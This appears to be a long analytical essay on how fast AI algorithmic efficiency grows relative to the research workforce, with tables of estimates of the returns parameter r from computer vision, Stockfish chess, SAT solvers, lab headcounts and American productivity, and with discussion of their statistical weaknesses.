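*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 study on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes an experiment that separates the effect of newer training text from that of newer training recipes. The researchers chose one public recipe and one public collection of text to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of them. At their largest scale, 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe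 cut it by a factor of 3.7.

Changing both at once improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold, so the gains overlap a good deal, or the measurements are noisy. The researchers concluded that the gains were mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores, but that conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 15-fold total.

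A rate of 1.57-fold is also well below threefold. The researchers point out that their models were tiny by current standards and that many improvements help only larger ones, a problem that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues studied directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The experiment also left out text written by models and text bought from experts, which may account for much of the recent gain from data. But careful filtering probably helps small models more than large ones, so data's share of progress could be lower at the frontier. The experiment is good evidence that data can account for most of the progress, but weak evidence of how large its share is in the largest models.

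Better data is real progress, but it creates a mismatch in the comparison with the workforce. Somebody who writes practice problems for a data vendor raises the measured efficiency of algorithms but probably won't be included in a count of algorithm researchers. Anyone using the ratio would then credit the researchers with the vendor's work. Improvements in data may also run out sooner than improvements in algorithms. The corpora in the experiment were mostly different selections from the same archive of web pages, and more careful selection from a fixed archive can yield only limited gains.

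### Training costs and running costs

All the rates so far concern training compute. The cost of using a model has also fallen, for partly separate reasons. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks what customers pay to reach a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, and finds that the price fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Cheaper hardware and stronger competition account for part of the fall. After adjusting for these, the paper attributes a fall of about threefold a year to more efficient algorithms.

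In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes compares this figure with two that nearly match it: Ho and colleagues' halving every eight months, and a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Byrnes questions whether the agreement means much. Ho and colleagues measured the compute needed for training, while *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of use, so either could be badly wrong without contradicting the other.

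In image recognition, the efficiency of training models and the efficiency of running them improved at similar speeds. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to run a network at AlexNet's level fell 18-fold in five years, halving every 15 months, against 16 months for training. However, they had few data points. Developers of language models can also trade training compute against the compute needed to run the model. If a developer trains a small model on far more text than would be ideal for training alone, training takes more compute but every later use takes less. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, developers push frontier models up to 100 times past the ideal ratio of text to parameters for this reason. This lowers measured training efficiency, even though it is a sensible choice. Reasoning models raise measured training efficiency, because they get more out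 of the same training by using more compute on each answer, which a measure of training compute leaves out.

The distinction between training and running efficiency matters for automated research because the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run depends on how much compute each one needs to run, while the historical rates mostly describe training. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore models the compute that AI researchers run on. In Tadepalli's simulations, the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether a self-sustaining acceleration occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. Existing estimates of this rate differ by about a factor of ten, the largest disagreement for any of the inputs.

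### Missing compute figures since 2024

Estimates of algorithmic progress found by subtraction depend on the accuracy of the training compute figures, which have become less reliable. Cunningham and colleagues describe the data on models since 2024 as scarce and the estimates as uncertain, so they ask AI companies to publish the training compute of their newer models.

Developers publish little about how much compute post-training takes, so estimates meant to cover the whole training process rest mostly on pretraining figures. If post-training's share of the total has grown, part of what looks like faster algorithmic progress is uncounted compute. Training on text written by other models causes a similar error. DistilBERT, an early model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with only 3% of its training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used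 to train BERT.

Estimates of progress based on the compute needed to reach a fixed performance level can still be wrong if the compute figures are guesses. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the estimated training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 240 million-fold (5¹²) in a year. Ho discards that result as an obvious outlier. A smaller error of the same kind, which made progress look two or three times as fast as it was, would be much harder to spot.

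Scher had to leave out proprietary models without good compute estimates and expects that this made the measured rate too low, though no one outside the companies can check. The estimates that end in 2023 rest on better-documented models, so they are safer to compare with workforce growth over the same years. Pairing a tenfold rate from the mid-2020s with headcounts from the 2010s would mix two periods in which both efficiency and hiring may have grown at quite different speeds.

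## Who counts as a researcher, and how fast has their number grown?

Nobody keeps a count of the people who make AI algorithms more efficient, so analysts use proxies such as the number of people publishing papers on a topic, the number of employees at leading AI companies, or the money those companies spend on research. Estimates of growth range from 7% a year, for American programming jobs and computer science degrees, to a tripling every year at some laboratories. Measured in logarithms, the fastest rate is about 16 times the slowest. The estimates of algorithmic progress in the previous section differed by a factor of about eight.

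If efficiency and the workforce both triple every year, the growth-rate ratio is 1.0. If efficiency still triples but the workforce doubles, the ratio is 1.6. If the workforce grows by 20%, an illustrative figure for a very broad count of researchers, the ratio is 6.0. Efficiency grows equally fast in each case, so the ratio rises only because the workforce grows more slowly.

The workforce's apparent growth rate depends mostly on how broadly the analyst defines it. Erdil and colleagues give the example of chess programs, where one could count only the people working on the best chess engines or everyone in the world who researches game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from a smaller base. If a project expands from 5 people to 50 by recruiting from a field of 2,000, the narrow count rises tenfold while the broad count doesn't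 change. Narrow counts therefore tend to give lower estimates of *r* than broad counts.

The right measure of research input is the one that best predicts progress, but Erdil and colleagues think the data often can't identify it. In many fields, no available measure predicts progress significantly better than a model in which research has no effect at all, so researchers have to use judgment to choose one.

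### Authors of papers

For four kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues counted the unique authors of papers in OpenAlex, an open database that labels scholarly papers by concept. For computer vision they required two labels, "computer vision" and "deep learning". For the other fields they used one label each. Those fields were reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, SAT solvers, which work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints. The efficiency rates and growth-rate ratios in their paper imply the following growth in authors:

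| Field | Period | Growth in authors per year | Growth rate (log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision with deep learning | 2012–2022 | 89% | 0.64 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 58% | 0.46 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 9% | 0.08 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 8% | 0.07 |

At 89% a year, the number of authors in computer vision would have risen nearly 600-fold in ten years, and the profession can't have grown that much. Many of the new authors must have already worked on computer vision and entered the count when they switched to deep learning, which few people used before 2012. If their earlier experience helped them, they were already part of the research effort, so the true growth was slower and *r* is higher than this count suggests. One could drop the second label and count everyone in computer vision, but that would include many people whose work had nothing to do with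 neural networks. Erdil and colleagues say that their results are sensitive to this choice and that they have too little data to make it in a more principled way.

Author counts also miss people who don't publish. If a company stops publishing its methods, its researchers drop out of the count, but their discoveries keep making its models more efficient. The estimate of *r* is then too high. This probably mattered little for computer vision in the 2010s, when companies published a lot, but it is a bigger problem for language models in the 2020s.

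Conference attendance is a cruder measure of the same thing. Recruiters and salespeople attend as well as researchers, and an online option can raise attendance without any change in the amount of research. Once a conference fills its venue every year, its attendance stops growing however fast the field expands, which again makes *r* too high.

### Staff at the leading laboratories

Company headcounts include people who don't publish. Cunningham and colleagues say that staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year. They cite Epoch AI's figures for 2023 to 2025 and a 2025 paper by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, which covers OpenAI and Anthropic from 2022 to 2024. In their own calculation, they use threefold growth, the top of the range.

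Growth was certainly fast in 2023. The Information reported that Anthropic went from 85 employees to 300 during the year, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770. But the sources disagree about what happened next. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates growth mostly from the figures of market research firms, then repeats the exercise with Epoch AI's data, which come from company statements and press reports:

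| Company | Staff in 2025 (market research) | Growth per year (market research) | Growth per year (Epoch AI's data) | Ratio if efficiency triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7,400 | 2.0× | 1.7× | 1.6 or 2.1 |
| Anthropic | 2,300 | 2.4× | 3× | 1.3 or 1.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 6,700 | 1.4× | not given | 3.3 |

The market research firms do not publish their methods, which can include collecting profiles from LinkedIn. Their figure of 7,400 employees for OpenAI looks much too high, since the company would not reach that size until 2027 on the trend in Epoch AI's data. Dear Hueman's *OpenAI Plans to Nearly Double Staff to 8,000* (2026) cites a March 2026 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to have roughly 8,000 by the end of the year.

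However, Epoch AI's staff series has only 51 records across all companies, and Epoch AI warns that it lacks recent staff figures for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Some sources also give only the year of a headcount. The LessWrong post assigns those headcounts to 1 July and reports that other choices could change a growth rate by as much as 0.4, for example from 2.0-fold to 2.4-fold a year.

The choice of period matters even more than the choice of source. Epoch AI records 52 staff at OpenAI in 2016. By late 2023 OpenAI had 770, having grown a little under 1.5-fold a year. From then until March 2026, its staff grew about 2.1-fold a year. If efficiency tripled every year in both periods, *r* would be about 3 for the earlier one and 1.5 for the later one. The usual figure for a tripling of efficiency comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, while the usual figures for staff growth start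 in 2022 or 2023. Dividing one by the other compares a decade of progress with the hiring boom at the end of it, which makes *r* too low if hiring was slower in the earlier years.

Epoch AI's *AI Companies* aims to count full-time, permanent staff and leaves out part-time contractors who produce data. For a company like Google, it counts only the main AI division, so it includes OpenAI's support staff but excludes many of their counterparts at Google. When Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other big AI laboratory, the combined division had far more staff than DeepMind alone, but the merger did not increase the number of researchers worldwide.

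Most laboratories now sell products. Epoch AI found from job advertisements that sales and related work had become the largest hiring category at both OpenAI and Anthropic, after a sharp increase over the previous year. One advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, so the advertisements don't show how many salespeople the companies have, but they do suggest that researchers are a shrinking share of the staff.

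If researchers were a constant share of staff, their number would grow at the same rate as total staff, and either count could be used to measure growth. But if total staff triple in a year while the share who do research falls from 60% to 45%, the number of researchers grows only 2.25-fold. If efficiency also triples that year, the ratio is 1.4 instead of 1.0. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish their staff numbers by seniority and to separate researchers from engineers. Until they do, anyone who uses total staff is probably underestimating *r*, though it's hard to know by how much.

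### Spending divided by wages

Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by wages to get an "effective" number of researchers, instead of counting people. They did this for the whole economy and for Moore's law. For Moore's law, they compiled the research spending of dozens of semiconductor firms, as Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* describes.

Spending should be divided by pay because it can rise without any more research taking place. If a laboratory doubles both its staff and their pay, its payroll quadruples. If its efficiency triples over the same period, the ratio of log growth in efficiency to log growth in research input is 0.8 using raw spending and 1.6 after correcting for pay.

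Which wage to divide by is less obvious. Bloom and colleagues used the average earnings of college graduates, so a firm that pays three times that average is counted as having three researchers per employee. They reasoned that less talented people earn less, so spending automatically gives them less weight. This works tolerably when researchers earn somewhat more than other graduates, but badly at an AI laboratory. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports that the subsidiary had an average of 110 staff that year and spent £258 million on them, mostly in salaries and share awards. If an ordinary graduate costs £50,000 (a round number for illustration), the same money would pay for 5,160 graduates.

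I doubt anyone believes that these 110 people did the work of 5,160 graduates.

Part of the sum reflects OpenAI's valuation, because share awards cost more when the shares are worth more. A rise in the share price would add hundreds of "researchers" to this measure even if OpenAI hired no one. Dividing by OpenAI's own average pay avoids that problem, but it only recovers the headcount and doesn't account for skill.

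The correction is harder still for research budgets as a whole, because they cover computing as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing price index fits that mixture, since the price of computing falls quickly and wages do not.

### The dispute over chip researchers

The best-known criticism of this method concerns the 18-fold increase in chip researchers that Bloom and colleagues reported. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, show how four adjustments to the input could make that increase disappear:

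| Adjustment | Growth in researchers, 1971–2014 | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18× | 5 |
| Leave out research unrelated to semiconductors | 8× | 7 |
| Leave out semiconductor research unrelated to chip density | 4× | 11 |
| Allow for a fall in the researchers' average talent | 1× | no finite value |
| Allow for older, more bureaucratic firms | 0.5× | no meaningful value |

The last column divides the 35% annual growth in chip density by the growth of each input. The 35% is the same for every input, so an input that shows a smaller increase in researchers implies higher returns.

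Some of these adjustments are better supported than others. The reduction from 18 to 8 comes from Bloom and colleagues' own paper, which includes a version that leaves out other research. The next step rests on an assumption that the number of uses for semiconductors doubled. For talent, Guzey and colleagues assume that the typical chip researcher fell from the 99.75th percentile of ability to the 99.25th as the most gifted people moved into software. They draw on a long-running study of mathematically gifted American youths, in which those in the top 0.25% were about six times as likely to obtain a patent as those between the 99th and 99.25th percentiles. They infer from this that the average researcher came to produce a quarter as many ideas. But a person's chance of ever getting a patent is only a rough guide to how many ideas they have, and nobody has measured the decline in ability.

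Guzey and colleagues don't believe the final figures either. They call it extremely unlikely that the number of researchers needed stayed constant and present the exercise as a test of how robust the 18-fold figure is.

In a reply printed with the essay, Bloom and colleagues asked whether anyone really believed that the effective number of researchers working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005. Their original paper had argued that wages already correct for differences in talent. Guzey and colleagues answer that researchers' pay varies less than their output, so dividing by wages would still overstate the growth in research.

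The reply argues convincingly that chip research grew a lot, which is enough to show that exponential progress takes ever more effort, the paper's main claim. But estimating *r* requires knowing how much research grew, and even the two best-supported figures give different values of *r*, 5 and 7. Erdil and colleagues also think their statistical tests strengthen the criticism, because they found little evidence that Bloom and colleagues' measure of research drives productivity in the wider economy.

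### Ideas from outside

A count of staff at today's leading laboratories leaves out everyone else whose ideas those laboratories use, including university researchers. The Transformer, for example, relies on residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network. A team at Microsoft introduced them in 2015 for image recognition. Neither a count of the leading laboratories' staff nor a count of people working on language would include that team.

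An analyst could include the outsiders but give them less weight. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and triples their number every year, while the number of people doing related work elsewhere starts at 10,000 and grows by 20% a year. If each outsider contributes a twentieth as much as an insider, total effort rises from the equivalent of 600 insiders to 900 in the first year. If efficiency triples in that year, the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth, both measured in logarithms, is 2.7, compared with 1.0 for the laboratory alone and 6.0 for the outsiders alone. If each outsider contributes a hundredth as much as an insider, the ratio is 1.5.

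Nobody knows how much weight to give researchers outside the laboratories. It could be small, because many published ideas may fail in the largest models, and only the laboratories can afford to test them at that scale. But a laboratory gets those ideas for free and needs only a few of them to work.

The total also grows faster each year, even though each group grows at a constant rate, because the faster-growing laboratory becomes a larger share of the total. With a weight of a twentieth, effort grows 1.5-fold in the first year, 1.8-fold in the second and 2.2-fold in the third. This violates the ratio's assumption of steady growth, so a single growth rate for "the field" may not describe any long period well.

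These counts also omit staff at data vendors, and this omission can have the opposite effect. If the number of vendor staff has grown faster than the number of laboratory staff, leaving them out makes *r* too high.

### Skill and duplicated work

In a workforce that doubles every year, half the people have always joined in the past twelve months. This doesn't distort the comparison if the pattern is steady, because the share of beginners stays the same and effective labor grows at the same rate as headcount. A change in average skill does distort it. If staff triple in a year and average skill falls by a third, effective labor only doubles. If efficiency also triples that year, the ratio is 1.6 instead of 1.0.

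The average skill of machine learning researchers could have risen or fallen as the field grew. Laboratories that hire thousands of people may have to accept weaker candidates than when they hired dozens. Ekerdt and Wu (2023), cited by Erdil and colleagues, argue that even dividing spending by wages may not fully correct for this, because the latest researcher to join a field may be less productive than the average one. But AI has also become far more prestigious and better paid. Guzey and colleagues say that gifted people left the chip industry for software, and these people may well have raised the average in machine learning. It is also unclear how to add up people of different ability. Guzey and colleagues ask whether 100 mediocre researchers can do as well as one superstar. If they can't, no weighted headcount will capture the difference.

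Larger teams also duplicate work, and competing laboratories that keep their results secret are bound to rediscover some of each other's findings. Davidson's 2023 model uses a λ of 0.7 for this parallelization penalty, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.6 times as fast, and a tenfold increase makes it five times as fast.

The value of 0.7 is an assumption, and the available estimates are a weak test of it. Erdil and colleagues estimate a λ of 0.39 for the chess program Stockfish, which means that doubling the input speeds up progress by only about 30%. But they measure that input as the number of test games' worth of experiments completed each day, not the number of people. They do count people for computer vision, where their central estimate is 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.29 to 6.0. This interval rules out very little, since at its upper end doubling the number of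 researchers would make progress 64 times as fast.

The growth-rate ratio can be calculated without knowing λ, because it equals λ/β and so already includes the penalty for duplicated work. Adjusting staff growth for duplication before dividing would apply the penalty twice. For example, if efficiency triples while staff double, *r* is 1.6. Reducing the doubling to a 1.6-fold increase to allow for duplicated work would instead give 2.3, which is 1/β, the number of times efficiency doubles when the same researchers work twice as fast. This is higher than *r* because speeding up the same researchers avoids the duplicated work that comes with a larger team.

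## What returns have been found, and do they survive better statistics?

Most published estimates of *r* for software lie between 0.8 and 4, compared with about 0.3 for the American economy. Many are growth-rate ratios, and they draw on a few data series. Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones law of motion to six series: four kinds of software with very little data, the chess program Stockfish, and American productivity. The fitted value is close to the growth-rate ratio for some of the six, but about a third of it for chess.

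### Four fields with one growth rate each

For computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming, Erdil and colleagues could count the authors in every year, but they had only one average growth rate for efficiency. They combined the two using Bayesian inference, which starts with a spread of plausible values for each unknown, called the prior, and gives more weight to values that make the observed data likely. This produces a new, usually narrower spread. The table gives its median and the range that contains the middle 90% of the probability.

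| Field | Period | Efficiency doubles every | Growth-rate ratio | Median *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

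The prior for *r* was wide, with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.027 to 37.5, so a single growth rate removed most of the uncertainty. In computer vision, for example, the number of authors rose about 600-fold in ten years, while efficiency rose about 10,000-fold. If *r* were 0.2, that growth in authors would have raised efficiency only about fourfold, and if *r* were 5, it would have raised efficiency 78 trillion-fold, both far from the observed increase.

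The same observation is much less informative about λ and β separately than about *r*. For computer vision, the 90% interval for β runs from 0.22 to 4.05, an 18-fold range, while the interval for *r* covers a threefold range.

### How much the prior contributes

The medians for computer vision and reinforcement learning nearly match the growth-rate ratios. The setup already made some agreement likely, so the match doesn't strongly confirm the simple method.

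The law can't predict how much efficiency will grow over a period without the growth rate at the start. Nobody had that figure for these fields, so it needed a prior too. Erdil and colleagues centered the prior on the rate at which efficiency would grow on the field's balanced growth path, because efficiency and research effort have both grown exponentially in many fields. The ratio gives the right answer on that path. The prior allows for large departures from balance but treats balance as the typical case. Erdil and colleagues warn that this choice matters a lot. When efficiency has grown much more slowly than the assumed starting rate, the method tends to attribute the shortfall to diminishing returns, which lowers the estimate of *r*.

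The assumption matters less in a field that has expanded enormously. Suppose the true *r* is 1, with λ and β both equal to 1, and efficiency initially grows three times as fast as it would on the balanced path. The ratio would be 1.17 with a 600-fold rise in authors, as in computer vision, and 1.64 with a rise of a little over fourfold, as in linear programming. This probably explains much of why the interval for linear programming is so wide, with an upper end about 13 times its lower end.

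Computer vision has the narrowest interval of the four, but the calculation treats the nine-month doubling time as exact, although Erdil and Besiroglu, who estimated it, gave a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. With the growth in authors held fixed, a doubling time of 4 months gives a ratio of 3.3 and one of 25 months gives 0.52. Uncertainty about the efficiency measurement alone gives a wider range than the published interval for *r*.

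SAT solvers are the only one of the four fields whose interval lies entirely above 1. Epoch AI's summary describes none of the four medians as significantly above 1, which is true of the other three. I would not put much weight on the SAT result, because its efficiency figure is the least direct in the table. Erdil and colleagues derived it by combining the traditional two-year doubling of Moore's law with a statement in a paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. Progress on some SAT problems has been much faster than a doubling every two years, and on others much slower. If the typical doubling time were four years, the ratio would fall from 4.2 to 2.1.

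The estimates for the four fields also measure different kinds of efficiency. The computer vision figure measures the compute needed for training. The reinforcement learning figure measures sample efficiency, or how much practice a program needs to reach a given score, and a program can need less practice without needing less compute. Neither figure measures how efficiently a trained program runs, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that nobody knows how similar the returns are for training and running.

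One observation per field is also too few to check whether the Jones law fits. Erdil and colleagues still prefer the Bayesian estimate to the plain ratio, because the ratio depends on the same law and comes with no indication of its uncertainty.

### Chess

Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers have measured its strength and published the results since 2013. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of efficiency and a daily record of research input for Stockfish, which is far more data than any field of AI offers.

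The measurements start as Elo ratings, the scale on which chess players and programs are ranked. To turn ratings into efficiency, Erdil and colleagues used a rule from the Stockfish project that relates a program's rating to its speed:

$$\frac{A_{\text{new}}}{A_{\text{old}}} = e^{\Delta E/143}$$

Here $\Delta E$ is the gain in Elo points. A version rated 99 points higher counts as twice as efficient, because the old version would need about twice as much computing time to play equally well. Erdil and colleagues measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes to the program.

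Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the growth-rate ratio is 0.55/0.23, or about 2.4. Erdil and colleagues then estimated λ and β by maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed series most probable. They obtained λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, and therefore *r* = 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15.

The two answers differ because Stockfish was far from a balanced growth path. With an *r* of 0.825, a 23% yearly increase in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run, but Stockfish averaged 55%. According to the fitted law, a growth rate that far above the sustainable one falls by roughly a sixth each year, because the easier improvements run out faster than the extra testing can make up for.

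In a smooth version of the fitted law, efficiency that grows by an average of 55% a year in logarithmic terms rises about 245-fold over ten years. If testing had stayed at its original rate, efficiency would still have risen nearly 100-fold, so most of the improvement didn't depend on extra testing. The ratio compares the full 245-fold gain with the growth in testing, which makes extra testing look about three times as productive as it was.

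Maximum likelihood has its own weaknesses. Erdil and colleagues found that estimates of *r* depend substantially on the form of noise assumed, and there is little theory to guide the choice. They had to include noise because the Jones law produces a smooth curve, while the real series moves irregularly. Stockfish's efficiency, for example, jumped in 2020 when it adopted NNUE, a small neural network that evaluates positions. Ordinary bell-curve noise almost never produces a jump that large, and assuming it could have distorted the estimates, so they chose a distribution that allows occasional large upward jumps. Even with this distribution, simulations rarely produce a jump like the one in 2020.

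The conversion from Elo could also bias the result. It assumes that doubling speed adds 99 points at every level of play. If doubling speed adds fewer points for today's Stockfish than for the 2013 version, the formula understates recent progress. Growth would then seem to slow more than it did, and the fitted *r* would probably be too low.

Still, chess provides evidence that research input matters. Erdil and colleagues compared their model with one in which λ is zero, so that testing has no effect on progress. If testing had no effect, the full model would show an advantage this large about 0.4% of the time (*p* = 0.004). They also fitted both models to the first 80% of the data and used them to predict the rest. The full model assigned the later data about 16 times as high a probability. That advantage is modest, and they consider the evidence weaker than they would like.

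Tadepalli converts the standard error into a 95% interval for *r* of 0.53 to 1.12. This excludes the 2.4 obtained from the ratio, but *r* could still be above or below 1.

How much the chess result should influence a forecast about AI is a matter of judgment. Epoch AI gives chess more weight than the other four fields because chess has the best data. Eth and Davidson consider computer vision more relevant to the most advanced AI, even though its data are much poorer. The chess estimate of 0.825 also uses the number of tests as its input, so it measures the returns to testing. The returns to hiring could be higher or lower.

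### The American economy

Erdil and colleagues applied maximum likelihood to Bloom and colleagues' data on American productivity as well. The results differ from those for chess in almost every respect:

| | Stockfish | American productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-rate ratio | 2.4 | 0.27 |
| Fitted *r* | 0.825 | 0.245 |
| λ (standard error) | 0.39 (0.08) | 1.33 (0.82) |
| β (standard error) | 0.48 (0.07) | 5.42 (2.51) |
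| *p*-value for "research input has no effect" | 0.004 | 0.13 |

For the economy, better statistics barely change *r*. Productivity and research input both grew fairly steadily between 1948 and 2014, so the ratio was already a reasonable method.

λ and β can barely be estimated separately from the American series, which are closely correlated. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ multiplies the useful number of observations by 1 − ρ². The correlation here is 0.974, which leaves the equivalent of roughly three observations.

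Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data (bootstrapping). In six of them λ was negative, which would mean that additional research slows productivity growth. With those six included, the standard error of *r* was 17.4, too large for the estimate to be useful. Without them, the median was 0.251 and the standard error 0.056. The estimate of about 0.25 is therefore quite precise for anyone who already accepts that research raises productivity.

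Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that this measure of research has no influence on productivity (*p* = 0.13). They conclude that anyone who believes in the connection must have reasons independent of these data.

A test with the equivalent of three observations would often miss a real effect, so this result is not evidence that research has no effect. There are also good independent reasons to expect one, since people have to invent new technologies. The problem may be how Bloom and colleagues measured research. Still, the result means that the well-known figure of 0.3 depends on an assumption that the American data cannot confirm. In chess, the data support the assumption but contradict the ratio.

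Errors in measuring productivity would carry over directly into *r*, and the measurement can depend heavily on the economic model used. Erdil and colleagues give the example of China, where one study found that productivity grew 3.6% a year between 1978 and 2004, while another source implies growth close to zero. If both figures were divided by the same research series, the first would give a positive *r* and the second an *r* of about zero. American data are less disputed, but there too a model that attributes some growth to better use of existing resources attributes less to new ideas, and so gives a lower *r*.

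### When progress attracts researchers

All six estimates assume that research effort causes progress, but progress can also attract researchers. Many of the researchers who moved into deep learning after 2012 did so because it had started to work. Economists call this problem endogeneity, and none of the estimates corrects for it.

In the chess data, developers may change how much they test in response to the improvements available, which could bias the estimate of λ in either direction. The fit infers λ from whether efficiency grows faster when there is more testing. If a promising idea such as NNUE leads developers to run more tests, testing and progress rise together even if the additional tests contribute little, and the estimate is too high. If developers instead test more when improvements become scarce, heavy testing coincides with slow progress, and the estimate is too low. Erdil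 and colleagues could not determine which effect dominates, and they accept that correcting for this bias might overturn their finding that testing matters.

The growth-rate ratio is less sensitive to why people join the field. If the Jones law holds and the field is on its balanced path, the ratio equals *r* whether researchers came for the money, the prestige or the recent results. It gives the wrong value for *r* when something other than research drives progress.

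Suppose cheaper chips produced all the progress in computer vision, and each doubling of efficiency attracted enough newcomers to increase the number of authors by 60%. The growth-rate ratio would be about 1.5, almost the same as the figure in the table, even though researchers had contributed nothing. It would measure how strongly success attracts people. Researchers did contribute, since people had to invent the algorithms. But if something else produced part of the gain, the ratio includes that part as if researchers had produced it, and *r* comes out too high.

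The standard remedy is what economists call an instrument, something that changes research effort and affects progress in no other way. For example, a company might lend Fishtest, which tests changes to Stockfish, a thousand idle machines because of a slump in its own business. If Stockfish's efficiency then grew faster, the extra testing would be the likely cause. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument with enough data but found none. They doubt that one would rescue the American result, because instruments usually make estimates noisier.

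### Estimates for language models

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, extended the Bayesian method to language models. They measured research input by counting natural language processing papers that used deep learning. In Tadepalli's summary of their results, the central estimate for *r* is 1.89, with an interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The whole interval is above 1, as it is for SAT solvers.

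Ho and Whitfill also reran the computer vision analysis with papers as the input. Their central estimate of *r* was 1.26, compared with the 1.44 that Erdil and colleagues obtained by counting authors. The number of papers probably grew faster than the number of authors. Counting papers has the advantage of giving more weight to productive researchers. But if researchers began to split their work into more papers, the count exaggerates the growth of research and makes the estimate of *r* too low.

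The estimate of 1.89 has the same weakness as the other Bayesian estimates, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for efficiency and had to assume it was constant. They suspect that reasoning models may have sped up progress. They also doubt that the Jones law still applies when research input grows by orders of magnitude within a few years, because economists developed it for economies where inputs grow by a few percent a year.

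Measuring staff at the leading laboratories gives lower values. Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency growth into a rate of 0.92 a year in logarithms and divides it by staff growth of 0.86, which gives an *r* of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli acknowledges that the periods do not match. The staff figures mostly start in late 2022, while the most heavily weighted efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025. Ho and Whitfill's figures of 1.1 for efficiency and 0.85 for OpenAI's staff would give about 1.3 if labor were the only input, but Ho and Whitfill also count computing power.

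Eth and Davidson's best guess is higher, at roughly 1 to 4. They start from the estimates for computer vision and other software, then adjust upward for two kinds of progress that those estimates leave out. They think post-training and the tools built around a finished model could raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities that do not show up as savings in compute could plausibly double it again. They put *r* even higher for computer hardware, at around 7 historically and 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though they suspect these figures are somewhat too high.

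The upward adjustments are reasonable for an estimate based on image labeling or text prediction. Applying them to newer estimates of efficiency growth, such as Whitfill and colleagues' 3.5-fold or Ho's tenfold a year, would count some gains twice, because those estimates already cover the whole training process.

Many of these central values fall between about 1 and 2, but they are not independent. Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month doubling time for computer vision underlies the estimate of 1.44 and is one of the four rates in Tadepalli's pool. Tadepalli also lists an estimate of 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) by Davidson and Houlden, which again relies on computer vision. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation could affect the economy, uses a default of 1.25 for software and cites Erdil and colleagues' results for fields such as computer vision and chess. An error in the computer vision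 figure would therefore move several of these estimates in the same direction.

A more independent estimate comes from *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025), which fits five decades of AI research output to a function of labor and computing resources. It estimates the elasticity of output with respect to labor at 0.8, so 10% more labor yields roughly 8% more output. This elasticity is closer in meaning to λ than to *r* because it doesn't measure how quickly further progress gets harder.

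### What different growth rates imply

In their own calibration, Cunningham and colleagues set *r* for language models to 1 by dividing a yearly tripling of efficiency by a yearly tripling of research effort. Other published growth rates would have given them very different answers. The other entries in this grid are simple arithmetic on such rates, with headcount as the only input, and should not be mistaken for published estimates of *r*:

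| Yearly growth of efficiency | Headcount grows 3× a year | Headcount grows 2× a year | Headcount grows 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.37 | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| 2.5× | 0.83 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 3× | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 3.5× | 1.14 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 10× | 2.10 | 3.3 | 5.7 |

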